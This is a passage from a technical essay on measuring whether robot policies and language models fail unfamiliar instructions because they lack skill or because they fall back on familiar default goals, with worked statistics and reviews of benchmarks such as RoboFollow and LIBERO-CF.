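| Spatial relations, L3 | 44.9% | 43.8% | 17.4% |
| Object properties, L0 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 16.6% |
| Object properties, L1 | 77.5% | 69.4% | 18.5% |
| Object properties, L2 | 32.4% | 24.6% | 23.1% |
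| Object properties, L3 | 34.2% | 26.7% | 19.3% |

In the spatial scene, the Execution Score was never more than two points below the Intent Score. The robot usually completed the movement when it chose the right target, so most of the drop came from choosing the wrong one. In the object scene, failure to complete the movement accounted for up to eight points at the harder levels, far less than the fall in the Intent Score.

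The last column roughly shows how much credit a robot can get without knowing the goal. At L2 in the object scene, the instruction raised the Intent Score by only about nine points, from 23.1% to 32.4%. At L0 it raised the score by more than 80 points. π0.5 was therefore using its instructions, but how much they helped depended heavily on whether it had seen them before.

The familiar and held-out goals match even more closely in a third scene, where the robot moves a slab to a target while following a rule about its route. At L2, a familiar instruction such as "avoid passing over the red slab" becomes "pass over the green slab", which requires the same route and final position. π0.5 completed 81.3% of trials with the familiar instructions and none with the new ones, a drop that difficulty of movement cannot explain.

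A low Intent Score does not distinguish default-goal collapse from a failure to understand, because it doesn't record which wrong target the robot chose. Guo and colleagues found signs of poor understanding. When they asked the vision-language part of π0.5 20 questions about the objects in the second scene, such as the colour of the rightmost cube, it answered three correctly. Training for movement may have damaged its ability to answer in words more than its ability to see. Even when it answered correctly, the robot did the wrong thing about half the time.

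Lack of demonstrations does not seem to be the main cause of the gap between L0 and L2. In a separate experiment on the object scene, doubling the demonstrations of each task from 25 to 50 raised π0.5's Intent Score at every level, but the gap stayed at about 55 points. A stronger vision-language model did not close the gap either. Qwen3-VL answered 19 of the 20 questions correctly before robot training, but a policy built on it had an Intent Score of only 31.1% at L2, compared with 67.9% at L0.

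### An unmatched comparison on a real robot

Guo and colleagues also ran π0.5 on a real robot, with eight instructions from its training and eight held-out ones. The model carried out the familiar instructions in 20 of 40 trials (50%) and the held-out ones in 6 of 40 (15%). They point out that the two sets contained different tasks, not matched pairs.

The familiar set had four instructions to pick up an object and four to stack one object on another, while the held-out set had six pick-up instructions and two stacking instructions.

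| | Familiar instructions | Held-out instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up | 14 of 20 (70%) | 6 of 30 (20%) |
| Stacking | 6 of 20 (30%) | 0 of 10 (0%) |

The familiar set had more stacking, which was harder, so the mix of tasks probably made the overall gap look smaller than it was. With equal numbers of each type, the held-out average would be 10% instead of 15%. But the objects and destinations also differed, and success varied widely within the familiar set. The robot picked up "the larger red object" in all five trials but "the blue cylinder" in only one. The pilot therefore cannot show how much of the 35-point gap came from the new instructions, or how often the robot pursued a familiar goal instead of the held-out one.

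Some of the instructions may have referred to the same object in different words. The robot picked up "the leftmost cube" in three of five trials and "the rightmost cube" in all five, but never picked up "the red cube" in five trials. If the only cubes were the red and blue ones named in the instructions, and they stayed in place, then the red cube was either the leftmost or the rightmost, and the robot could often pick it up. In at least one of the failed red-cube trials, it reached for the blue cube. Five trials per instruction are too few for a firm conclusion, but testers could run a matched test by planning pairs of instructions that refer to the same object and recording which object the robot reaches for.

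### Whether newer robot policies do better

π0.7 appears to follow unfamiliar instructions considerably better than π0.5. Its training included more varied data, along with more detailed descriptions, pictures of intermediate goals and notes on how well each demonstration went. Ai and colleagues tested it on two tasks that reversed a habit from the training data. In the first, the robot had always put rubbish in a bin and dishes in a tub, and now had to do the opposite. In the second, it had always moved food from a fridge to a microwave and now had to move it back. π0.7 did much better than π0.5 and an intermediate model, π0.6, on both tasks.

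The first task is fairly well matched because the objects and containers stay the same and only the pairing changes. If a robot can put a cup in the tub and a wrapper in the bin, swapping the two destinations should require little new skill, although a large plate might not fit in the bin as easily. The second task is less well matched because taking food out of a microwave and putting it in a fridge requires different movements from the familiar task. An older model could therefore fail at it without having a default goal.

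To succeed at the second task, π0.7 needed pictures as well as the written instruction. A separate model generated these pictures to show what the scene should look like a few seconds later. The robot succeeded with them, so it could evidently make the movements. Its trouble with words alone must have come from working out what to do or from a tendency to default to the familiar task. But the pictures also broke the task into short stages, so they may have helped with planning too.

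Guo and colleagues did not test π0.7 on RoboFollow, so π0.7's results cannot be compared directly with π0.5's. The improvement shows that weak instruction-following is not a fixed limit of VLAs.

### Common and rare versions of the same language task

Language models are easier to test with matched pairs because researchers can change one detail of a task and keep the rest the same. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) did this with models that are now several generations old. One task was to decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. The only common shifts are 13, which people use to hide spoilers on internet forums, and 1 and 3, which often appear in explanations of ciphers.

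The prompts gave the shift and an example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of shift-cipher sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. If larger shifts were harder because they take more counting, accuracy for a shift of 2 should fall between the other two. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) uses shift ciphers because the number of steps a shift takes is not correlated with how common it is.

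GPT-4 showed the same pattern on other tasks:

| Task | Common version | Rare version |
|---|---|---|
| Make an acronym | From first letters: 76% | From second letters: 3% |
| Calculate with a number | Multiply by 9/5 and add 32: 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31: 0% |
| Sort words | Alphabetically: 80% | In reverse: 32% |
| Encode English | Pig Latin, with the ending "-ay": 39% | An invented version with "-uv": 13% |

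The common calculation converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. McCoy and colleagues compared the two formulas once with the same inputs and once with inputs chosen to give the same answers, in case some numbers were easier to write than others. The accuracy gap remained in both tests. To check whether sorting in reverse is harder in general, they also had GPT-4 sort numbers. Ascending and descending order appear about equally often in internet text, and GPT-4's accuracy was nearly equal too, at 82% and 80%.

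These pairs give strong evidence that familiarity affected success, but not all the published examples of wrong answers suggest a default goal. Asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, GPT-4 answered 457.6. The correct answer is 490.2 and the Fahrenheit conversion would have given 622.4, so the model had not simply done the familiar calculation. In one example of a rare form of Pig Latin, where words beginning with a vowel should end in "-yay", the model kept writing the more common "-ay". That looks more like a return to a default, though the model may have copied the ending from the other words in the sentence, which correctly ended in "-ay". These examples don't show how often each kind of error occurred, but testers could find out by classifying all the answers.

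### How later language models compare

The gap shrank once developers trained models to reason before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated five of the pairs with OpenAI's o1. Its accuracy was similar on the common and rare versions. For acronyms, it was 100% on the common version and 99.9% on the rare one.

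Scores this close to 100% leave little room for a difference, so the researchers made some tasks harder. o1 sorted lists better in alphabetical order than in reverse when every word began with the letter "i". It decoded a shift of 13 better than a shift of 12 when the hidden message was an unlikely sequence of words. It also used far more reasoning text on the rare acronyms than on the common ones, although its accuracy was almost the same. A matched test therefore needs tasks that the agent sometimes fails even when they are familiar. Testers should also record effort, because a robot that needs twice as long for an unfamiliar request may succeed only when there is no time limit.

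Better instructions can close some of the remaining gap. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) tested a method that writes a general strategy for a task and adds it to the prompt. On shift ciphers, the method helped most with the less common shifts, possibly because the strategy included instructions for handling the end of the alphabet. But GPT-4o got worse, often because it put the letters "s" and "t" in the wrong positions. Such mistakes are execution errors unrelated to a default goal.

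Sharma and Chopra (2026) found a larger gap in *EsoLang-Bench*, which gave models the same 80 programming problems in familiar and rare programming languages. The best models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript, but no model solved more than 11.2% in any of five rare languages. However, the familiar and rare versions were not matched in difficulty. The rare languages were designed to be awkward (in one, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning), so a programmer who had practised both kinds would still find Python easier.

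The low scores also depended on how the models had to work. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming* (2026), a follow-up on four of the languages, GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems when it worked as a coding agent, though it had scored no more than 11.2% in any language in the original test. The strongest agents usually wrote Python programs that generated code in the rare language, then ran the code to find mistakes. When the researchers forbade this method, success fell by as much as 63 percentage points. The model could solve the problems by using a familiar language, but the test without tools did not show this. Testers should therefore measure the ceiling with the same tools and time that the tested agent has.

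### Whether a rare task can be equally hard for a learner

A shift of 2 is no harder than a shift of 3 for a program that counts along the alphabet, but it may be much harder for a model that has memorised which letter stands for which under a shift of 3. The tasks have the same requirements, but the model has had more practice with one of them. Similarly, most people can recite the alphabet forwards without thinking but find it takes effort to go backwards, even though the letters are the same.

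McCoy and colleagues' argument does not depend on the two versions being equally hard for the model. They wanted to show that its accuracy depends on how common a task is, and lack of practice with rare tasks can cause that. Testers looking for default-goal collapse need to rule out lack of practice. A model that never learned a shift of 2 lacks an ability, so its failure is not collapse, however well the testers matched the ciphers.

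It is better to give the agent practice at every part of the held-out goal, but not at the combination. Practising the combination would remove the difference, but the goal would no longer be held out. RoboFollow does this with words, by including "red" and "cube" in training but not "red cube". The cup robot's engineers could train it to push blue cups aside when told to "push the blue cup", and to fetch red and green cups when asked. It would then have practised recognising blue cups, responding to the word "blue" and carrying cups of the same size and weight. If it still brought the red cup when asked to fetch the blue one, lack of practice at any single part would be a poor explanation. It might still be unable to combine the parts, so the engineers should also hold out "push the green cup". If the robot obeys that request, it can combine a familiar action with a familiar colour in a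 way it has never practised.

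## Calculating how much of the failure inability explains

An agent can fail at a held-out goal both because it lacks some of the required skill and because it falls back on its default goal. Testers can estimate how many percentage points of the failure each cause accounts for using a removal test, a control for clutter and a ceiling.

### Dividing a shortfall into parts

Suppose the cup robot's engineers ask it for the blue cup in three scenes, with 200 trials in each. They also run 200 trials with a second robot of the same design that trained on blue cups.

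| Robot and scene | Success |
|---|---|
| Trained on blue cups, full table (the ceiling) | 90% |
| Original robot, full table | 20% |
| Original robot, green bowl removed | 26% |
| Original robot, red cup removed | 60% |

The original robot falls 70 points short of the ceiling. Subtracting each success rate from the next divides the shortfall into three parts:

| Part of the shortfall | Calculation | Points | 95% interval |
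|---|---|---|---|
| Clutter | 26 − 20 | 6 | −2 to 14 |
| Competition from the red cup | 60 − 26 | 34 | 25 to 43 |
| Unexplained | 90 − 60 | 30 | 22 to 38 |

The intervals come from the usual formula for the difference between two success rates. For the red cup, the margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{200} + \frac{0.26 \times 0.74}{200}} \approx 0.09$$

or about 9 points either way. The interval for clutter includes zero, so these trials don't establish that clutter mattered at all. The 26% figure appears in two of the calculations. If bad luck made it too low, the estimate for clutter is too small and the estimate for the red cup is too large by the same amount.

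The division depends on several assumptions:

- The green bowl gets in the way as much as the red cup does, apart from any attraction the red cup has.
- Taking the red cup away does not confuse the robot by making the table look unfamiliar.
- The robot's successes without the red cup come from following the request, which the engineers check by asking for other objects too.
- The second robot differs from the first only in having trained on blue cups.
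- The trials are independent of one another.

Inability may not account for all of the last 30 points, although it is the obvious explanation. A default tied to a place or a movement would persist after the red cup is removed and add to the 30 points. Any confusion about the changed table would also add to them. If the assumptions hold, 30 points is closer to the maximum that inability could explain than to an estimate of what it does explain.

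The size of each part also depends on the order in which the engineers consider the causes. Ignoring clutter, suppose the robot goes for the blue cup in 30% of trials with the red cup present and 90% without it, and completes two thirds of its attempts. It then succeeds in 20% of trials with the red cup and 60% without it, so removing the red cup adds 40 points. If the engineers first improve its grip so that it completes 90% of attempts, the success rates become 27% and 81%, and removing the red cup adds 54 points. The red cup diverts the robot equally often in both cases, but this prevents more successes when the robot is more skilled.

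A proportion avoids this problem. With the red cup, the robot loses two thirds of the successes it would otherwise have had, both before and after its grip improved. In the original example, the proportion is $(60-26)/60$, or about 57%. Engineers should report the proportion along with the difference in percentage points, particularly when they compare robots of different skill.

### Choosing the target and completing the task

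The engineers can also divide success into two stages. If a robot has to touch an object to complete a task with it, then

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{touch}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{touch})$$

The last term, the stage ratio, is the share of trials with a touch that end in success. At first sight it measures the robot's skill once it has chosen the right target. Fang and colleagues published both of the rates needed to calculate it, for LIBERO-CF's spatial tasks with and without the training object:

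| Model | Stage ratio, full scene | Stage ratio, training object removed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1.1 / 6.8 = 16% | 14.4 / 31.9 = 45% |
| π0 | 34.4 / 70.9 = 49% | 51.1 / 92.7 = 55% |
| π0.5 | 24.4 / 39.3 = 62% | 54.4 / 68.5 = 79% |

π0.5's success rose by 30 points after the removal. If its stage ratio had stayed at 62%, touching the requested object more often would have raised success to about 42.5%, a gain of 18 points. The other 12 points came from completing more of the trials in which it touched the object. Taking the two changes in the opposite order gives 23 points and 7 points. Either way, most of the gain came from reaching the requested object more often.

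The stage ratio rose for all three models when the training object was removed, even though removing an object does not teach a robot to grip. Part of the reason may be that some touches are accidental. If the robot knocks the requested object on its way to the training object, the trial counts as a touch followed by a failure, which lowers the ratio. These accidental touches should be less common once the training object is gone. In the full scenes, π0 touched the requested object in 70.9% of trials and the training object in 37.1%, so it touched both in at least 8%.

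The ratio can also change because different trials reach the second stage. Suppose the cup robot completes 90% of its attempts when the blue cup is close and 30% when it is far away, and the engineers run 100 trials at each distance. With the red cup present, the robot tries for the blue cup 50 times when it is close and 10 times when it is far. It succeeds in 48 of these 60 attempts, or 80%. Without the red cup, it tries 90 times at each distance and succeeds in 108 of 180 attempts, or 60%. Its overall success rate per attempt is 20 points lower without the red cup, although its success rate at each distance is the same.

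Comparing trials with the cup in the same position removes this particular bias. Getting every trial to the second stage is a more thorough solution. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) does this for language models that operate websites. The researchers give the model a correct plan written by a person, then measure how many of its steps the model completes. The result applies to every task, including those the model would have planned badly. For the cup robot, drawing a box around the blue cup could do the same, if the robot follows such boxes.

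The ratio is also harder to interpret when touching the object is only a small part of the task. π0.5's ratio was 62% on the spatial tasks but 31% on LIBERO-CF's long tasks, where the robot has several steps left after first touching the object. It could fail at one of those steps because its gripper slipped or because it went back to the training task.

Recording which object the robot tried to pick up is better than recording touches. Fang and colleagues did this in their tests on a real robot arm. In one scene, the well-practised task was to pick up a roll of tape. These are π0.5's results when they asked for two objects it had hardly practised with, a mustard bottle and a can of Pringles:

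| Request | Went for the tape | Went for the mustard | Went for the Pringles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mustard | 3 trials, 3 successful pickups | 6 trials, 3 successful pickups | 1 trial, none successful |
| Pringles | None | 2 trials, 1 successful pickup | 8 trials, 2 successful pickups |

The robot failed 15 of the 20 requests. In nine of the failures it went for the right object but could not pick it up, in three it went for the familiar tape, and in three it went for the wrong unfamiliar object. Lack of skill was therefore the most common cause in this scene, and half of the wrong choices were of something other than the default object. Going for the right object in the three tape trials might not have produced three more successes, because the robot picked up the mustard in only half of its attempts and would probably have failed some of those trials anyway.

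### Comparing performance with what the agent's abilities allow

Without a familiar object to remove, testers can estimate what an agent should achieve from its performance on smaller tasks. Everitt and colleagues did this for language models that stack virtual blocks. They define goal-directedness as

$$\text{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{actual}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{full}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}$$

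Here $R$ is the score on a task, such as the height of a tower, and $\mathbb{E}$ means its average. "Actual" refers to the model itself, "random" to an agent that chooses at random, and "full" to an agent that makes full use of the model's abilities.

For example, suppose that with a set of blocks, random choices give a tower of 15 cm, full use of the model's abilities would give 18 cm, and the model builds one of 17 cm. Its goal-directedness is $(17-15)/(18-15) \approx 0.67$, because it gained two thirds of the extra height it could have gained over random choices. A model that is worse at measuring might be capable of only 17 cm. If it also built a 17 cm tower, it would score 1, because it would have used all its ability.

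The difficult part is estimating the score for full use. In the simplest task, building the tallest possible tower from two blocks, each block is between 5 and 10 cm high and a measurement has a typical error of 10% of the height. A single measurement of an 8 cm block is therefore off by about 0.8 cm, while the average of 16 measurements is off by about 0.2 cm. The researchers estimated the score for full use with a simulation:

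1. Take the true block heights from one of the model's runs on the tower task, along with the height of the tower it built.
2. For each block, draw an error at random from those the model made when estimating heights was its only task.
3. Add the error to the true height to get the height the model might have estimated.
4. Pick the two blocks with the greatest estimated heights.
5. Add up the true heights of those two blocks. This is the score for full use.
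6. Add up the true heights of two blocks picked at random. This is the random score.

Repeating these steps 10,000 times and averaging gives the figures for the formula. The simulated agent makes the same mistakes the model makes when measuring carefully, so poor measuring ability does not lower the model's goal-directedness.

Three other tasks required more abilities. In one, the model divided blocks of known height into two towers as close in height as possible. In another, it also had to build the towers, while random actions replaced a fifth of its own and passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted it. The last task combined all of this with measuring. The researchers separately tested how many arrangements a model could think of, how well it calculated their heights, how well it picked the best one and how reliably it built a given arrangement.

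They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each model 30 times on every task and subtask with three, four and five blocks. Most models did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and on the tasks that involved measuring, their shortfall was too small for the researchers to be sure it was real.

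Low success did not always mean low goal-directedness. No model did the planning-and-building task perfectly, but two models were highly goal-directed on it, so their failures mostly came from limited ability. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a given arrangement but did no better than the other models on the larger task, so they scored lower on goal-directedness.

The researchers also checked whether the models did worse on the larger tasks because the conversation was longer. They took the Gemini models through the subtasks one by one in a single conversation, and the models generally did better than when they had to organise the same work themselves. Length alone therefore doesn't explain the shortfall, although Gemini 1.5 Flash was sometimes an exception. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but its towers were much shorter than its abilities allowed.

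### Why a low score does not identify a default goal

A low score is evidence that an agent left some ability unused, but it doesn't show what the agent did instead. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, went ahead without them, and built a poor tower. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained such models to keep their answers short or finish promptly, which would conflict with careful measuring. But the formula gives the same result for a model with a habit of brevity as for one that loses track of the task. To identify a default, testers need a separate measure of it, such as the number of red cups the robot brings.

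*GDM paper*, an online commentary on the study, notes that the method also works only for tasks that divide cleanly into subtasks whose results predict the result of the whole. It puts Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 above 95% and GPT-4 above 70%, and concludes that the measure is mostly saturated. If so, these block tasks would be little use for comparing today's much stronger models, though the formula could still work with harder tasks.

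Arghal and colleagues tested a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, on text-based mazes and compared each of its moves with the best possible move. Accuracy fell as the mazes became larger and had more walls, so a low score could reflect limited ability as much as weak pursuit of the goal. But reflecting or rotating a maze, or swapping its start and finish, made no significant difference, as one would expect if the model responds to the task and not to a particular layout.

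They also tested whether a useless key could act as a rival goal. They built mazes with two equally short routes, put the key on one of them, and ran about 100 trials with the key and 100 in identical mazes without it. If the model had no preference between the routes, it would have picked up the key in about half the trials, but it did so in 67.3%. It reached the requested goal in 71.4% of trials with the key and 75.5% without. With so few trials, a four-point difference could easily be chance, so the experiment did not establish that the model's attraction to the key caused it to fail.

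### Whether separate abilities add up to the whole task

The cup robot's engineers could use the same approach. The robot's four abilities are each at 90%, so their product predicts a 66% success rate, but the robot succeeds in 20% of trials. If random movement counts as zero, the robot's goal-directedness is $20/66$, or about 0.30. The prediction is close to the robot's 60% success rate without the red cup, which makes both estimates of its ability more believable.

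However, multiplying the rates assumes that the four abilities fail independently. If poor light causes every failure, all four may fail in the same trials, and the robot should succeed in 90% of trials. If no two failures ever coincide, it should succeed in only 60%. The four test results are therefore consistent with any overall success rate from 60% to 90%.

Everitt and colleagues make a similar assumption when their simulation draws a separate error for each block. Suppose a model overestimates every block's height by 1 cm in half of its runs and underestimates it by 1 cm in the rest. The model will still pick the two tallest blocks, because the error is the same for every block in a run. The simulation mixes errors from different runs, so the simulated agent will sometimes pick the wrong blocks. The simulation will then underestimate what the model can do and make the model look more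 goal-directed than it is. The researchers note that a score above 1 is a sign that they have misjudged the model's abilities.

Multiplying the success rates of individual steps works fairly well in some settings. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained language models on single operations in four symbolic systems, including the moves of a Rubik's Cube, then tested them on problems that chained two to five operations. To measure each step separately, they gave the model the correct result of the previous step. The correlation between the product of the step success rates and success on the whole problem ranged from 0.69 to 0.96. This is good evidence that the product can predict which problems a model will fail more often, but weaker evidence that it predicts the exact success rate, because the correlation would be just as high if the models always succeeded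 half as often as predicted.

The product is a less trustworthy prediction for messier tasks. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of language-model agents, concludes that skill at the parts of a task does not reliably lead to success on the whole. Agents that make most individual tool calls correctly, or satisfy most of the constraints on a plan, frequently fail the complete task, possibly because most agents have limited ability to notice and undo an early mistake. A cup robot that falls short of the predicted 66% may therefore just be poor at combining steps, so its success on a familiar goal that requires all the same steps is a safer basis for the prediction than the product.

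### What it means when an agent reaches neither goal

Testers often record only whether the agent reached the requested goal. If they also record whether it reached the default goal, they can distinguish reaching the default goal from reaching neither. When Brown and Young measured their maze agents' preferences, they recorded which object the agent reached first in each two-object episode, or that it had reached neither after 200 steps.

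They summarised the results with Elo scores, which chess federations use to rate players. If objects $A$ and $B$ have scores $V_A$ and $V_B$, the probability that the agent picks $A$ over $B$ is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(V_A - V_B)/400}}$$

Brown and Young entered "neither" as a third competitor and fixed its score at zero. An object with a positive score is one that the agent is more likely to reach than to end the episode with nothing. Two invented agents, with 100 episodes each, show why this matters:

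| | Reached A | Reached B | Reached neither | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 191 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 6 | 2 | 92 | −474 | −665 |

Both agents reach A three times as often as B, and the difference between the scores is 191 in each case. But the second agent hardly pursues either object, and it would be a mistake to call A its default goal based on six episodes. A tester who left out the "neither" episodes would miss this and conclude that the two agents had the same preference. Most of the real agents had negative scores for most objects, although those trained on a greater variety of colours and shapes pursued more objects.

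"Neither" can mean that the agent did not pursue the objects or that it could not reach them. Agents probably did not run out of time in these mazes, which had only 64 squares and no unreachable areas. Trouble seeing the object is harder to rule out. Black objects were the same colour as the walls, and black was the feature that attracted agents least. An agent might ignore a black cross because it does not tend to seek crosses or because it mistakes the cross for a wall.

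The scores were 89.73% accurate on pairs left out of the fitting, compared with 50% for guessing. This figure excludes near-ties, where the two objects' shares differed by less than 10 percentage points. The predicted shares were off by about nine percentage points on average, so the scores are better at identifying an agent's favourite than at giving exact rates.

Counting the trials in which the cup robot brings nothing helps show how many successes it loses to the default. Suppose it brings the blue cup in 40 of 200 trials, the red cup in 110 and nothing in 50. After the engineers remove the red cup, it brings the blue cup in 120 trials and nothing in 80. The 110 red-cup trials have been replaced by 80 more successes and 30 more failures. If we counted only red cups, we would attribute a loss of 55 percentage points to the default, but removing the red cup raised the success rate by only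 40 points, and some of that gain may be due to less clutter. The other 15 points were probably failures that the robot's skill at fetching the red cup had hidden.

### How many trials and how many agents

The 9-point margin for the red cup's effect applies to 200 independent trials per scene. Halving it would take four times as many trials, or 800 per scene.

Trials are often not independent, because engineers repeat the same set-up. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), for example, ran each model 50 times but had ten versions of the task, so each version came up about five times. If a model behaves much the same way whenever it meets the same version, the 50 runs give little more information than ten. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the variance by

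$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of trials per set-up and $\rho$ is the correlation between trials of the same set-up. If the cup robot's 200 trials consist of ten at each of 20 cup positions, and the correlation is 0.2, the variance is 2.8 times as large. The margin for the red cup's effect then grows from 9 points to about 15. It is usually better to use more positions than to repeat the same ones.

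More trials with one robot also don't show how another would turn out after the same training with a different seed, the random settings from which training starts. Suppose the engineers train five robots in the same way and find that the red cup lowers their performance by 10, 25, 34, 45 and 56 points. The average drop is still 34, but the 95% margin for the training method is about 22 points, even if the engineers measured each robot's drop perfectly. To make a claim about how such robots generally turn out, the engineers need to test many robots, not just run many trials with one.

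Brown and Young trained each of their agents with a single seed. The standard error of their 89.73% figure is only 0.18 points because the figure averages over nearly 300 agents with different training histories. They argue that this variety partly substitutes for repeated seeds. The variety supports the general finding that preferences are consistent, but showing that a particular training history produces a particular preference would require several agents with that history.

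Small errors can greatly change a ratio such as goal-directedness when its denominator is small. With three blocks, perfect choices make the tower only 1.25 cm taller on average than random ones, so an error of 0.25 cm in the model's average height would change its score by 0.2 or more. Everitt and colleagues calculated 95% intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the recorded results to see how much the score varies. They resampled the simulated towers but apparently not the measuring errors behind them, which came from 30 runs for each number of blocks. If so, their intervals are somewhat too narrow, and running the simulation more than 10,000 times would not fix this.

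Zero successes call for a different calculation, because the usual formula gives a margin of zero. If the true success rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After $n$ trials with no successes, testers can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about $3/n$. For 200 trials, the limit is 1.5%, but it is much looser for small numbers of trials. When Fang and colleagues gave π0.5 no demonstrations of picking up the left cup, it failed all ten trials. The exact limit for ten trials is 26%, so the robot might still have succeeded a quarter of the time over a longer test.

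This limit applies to success under the test's conditions, not to ability. Wang and colleagues treat a language model as lacking a capability if it produces no correct answer in a large number of attempts, such as 128. That rule would classify a fully collapsed robot as unable to fetch blue cups, even if it could easily fetch them with the red cup removed. The rule can also miss partial ability. A model that gets each of five steps right 30% of the time will solve the problem in about 0.24% of attempts, so it has a 73% chance of failing all 128.

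## Retraining, steering and probing the agent for unused ability

An agent that fails at a held-out goal in every scene the testers try may still have most of the ability it needs. Competence probes and removal tests leave the network alone, so they reveal an ability only if some scene or request brings it out. Testers can also retrain the agent briefly, change its internal activity while it acts, or read that activity directly. However, an intervention may supply the ability the testers are looking for.

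### Brief retraining

To apply the quick-tuning definition of capability from *Goal Misgeneralization*, testers need a second agent that shows how long learning from scratch takes:

1. Copy the agent, and set up an untrained control with the same design and random starting weights.
2. Tune both on the same few examples of the held-out goal, with the same number of updates.
3. Pause at regular intervals to measure the success rate of each, which gives two learning curves.
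4. Test both on goals and positions that the examples left out.
5. Check that the original agent can still reach its familiar goals.

Suppose the cup robot's engineers get these success rates on blue cups:

| Examples of fetching blue cups | Collapsed robot | Untrained control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 70% | 0% |
| 100 | 85% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 85% |

The robot needed only 10 examples to learn most of what the control learned from about 1,000, so it counts as capable. But the control also had to learn to reach, grip and carry, which may explain the whole difference. To check whether the robot already knew anything about the word "blue", the engineers could teach another copy to "fetch the dax cup", where "dax" is an invented word for some other unfamiliar colour. If "dax" takes 100 examples and "blue" takes 10, the robot probably knew something about blue cups before the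 test. If both take 10, it may just learn quickly.

Testing the robot on goals outside the tuning examples gives better evidence. The engineers could tune it on yellow and white cups, leave a red cup in every scene, and then ask for the blue one. If it now brings the blue cup, it cannot have learned from the examples what a blue cup looks like. But it may have learned from them to pay attention to colour words, which is one of the abilities in question, so even this result does not prove that the original robot understood the request.

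Training an agent on examples of the held-out goal can easily create the ability that the training is supposed to reveal. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 for their real robot arm and varied the number of demonstrations of four alternative tasks. The robot succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with no demonstrations of these tasks, 8 with one of each and 22 with two of each. On one task, putting a cup in a basket, success rose from none of ten trials to eight. With one demonstration, the robot already tended to choose the right goal in this scene but often failed to complete the task. The second demonstration may therefore have taught it how to place the cup, so the improvement doesn't show that it could nearly do the task all along.

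The researchers had no untrained control because they were measuring the value of extra data, not testing for hidden ability. Their fine-tuning was also longer than "two demonstrations" suggests, running for 10,000 updates of 32 samples each in the main real-robot experiments. Testers should therefore limit and report the number of updates as well as the number of examples.

Rewarding a robot's successes creates less new ability than showing it demonstrations, since reward can only strengthen behaviour the robot already produces now and then. But a fully collapsed robot never fetches the blue cup, so it never receives the reward.

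Slow learning is weak evidence of inability, because an old default can interfere with a new goal. Brown and Young trained some maze agents on two goals in succession that shared a colour or shape. The agents became more attracted to the shared feature, and much less attracted to the second goal's other feature than they would have been without the overlap. Red and blue cups share a shape, so tuning on blue cups could strengthen the robot's tendency to seek cups in general and teach it little about colour. Keeping a red cup in the tuning scenes helps, because the robot then has to use colour to succeed. The maze agents trained for three million steps at each stage, so brief tuning may have different effects.

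### Amplifying the difference the instruction makes

Fang and colleagues also developed a method that needs no demonstrations of the new task. Counterfactual Action Guidance calculates the robot's next movements twice, once with the instruction and once from the camera images alone. It then exaggerates the difference:

$$a_{\text{CAG}} = a_{\text{uncond}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{cond}} - a_{\text{uncond}})$$

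Here $a_{\text{cond}}$ is the action with the instruction, $a_{\text{uncond}}$ is the action without it, and $\omega$ is the guidance strength. At $\omega = 1$ the robot behaves as it ordinarily does, and at $\omega = 0$ the instruction has no influence.

Suppose the red cup is 10 cm to the right of the gripper and the blue cup is 10 cm to the left. From the images alone, the robot would move 10 cm to the right. The request for the blue cup changes this to 6 cm to the right, a difference of 4 cm to the left. With $\omega = 1.5$, the robot moves $10 + 1.5 \times (-4) = 4$ cm to the right, and with $\omega = 3$ it moves 2 cm to the left, so it reaches neither cup. It would need $\omega = 5$ to reach the blue cup.

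The training-free version of the method uses the same VLA for both calculations and leaves the instruction blank for the second. The other version trains a separate vision-only model on the original demonstrations. Fang and colleagues set $\omega$ to 1.5 for π0 and π0.5 and to 3 for OpenVLA-OFT, which relied more heavily on the images. The table shows the change in each rate on LIBERO-CF, in percentage points:

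| Model and version | Touched requested object | Completed requested task | Completed training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, training-free | +9.7 | +3.6 | −17.4 |
| π0.5, vision-only model | +15.5 | +8.5 | −24.7 |
| π0, training-free | +3.1 | 0.0 | −17.4 |
| π0, vision-only model | +8.5 | +0.8 | −19.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, training-free | +1.1 | +0.5 | −2.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, vision-only model | +6.6 | +1.7 | −37.6 |

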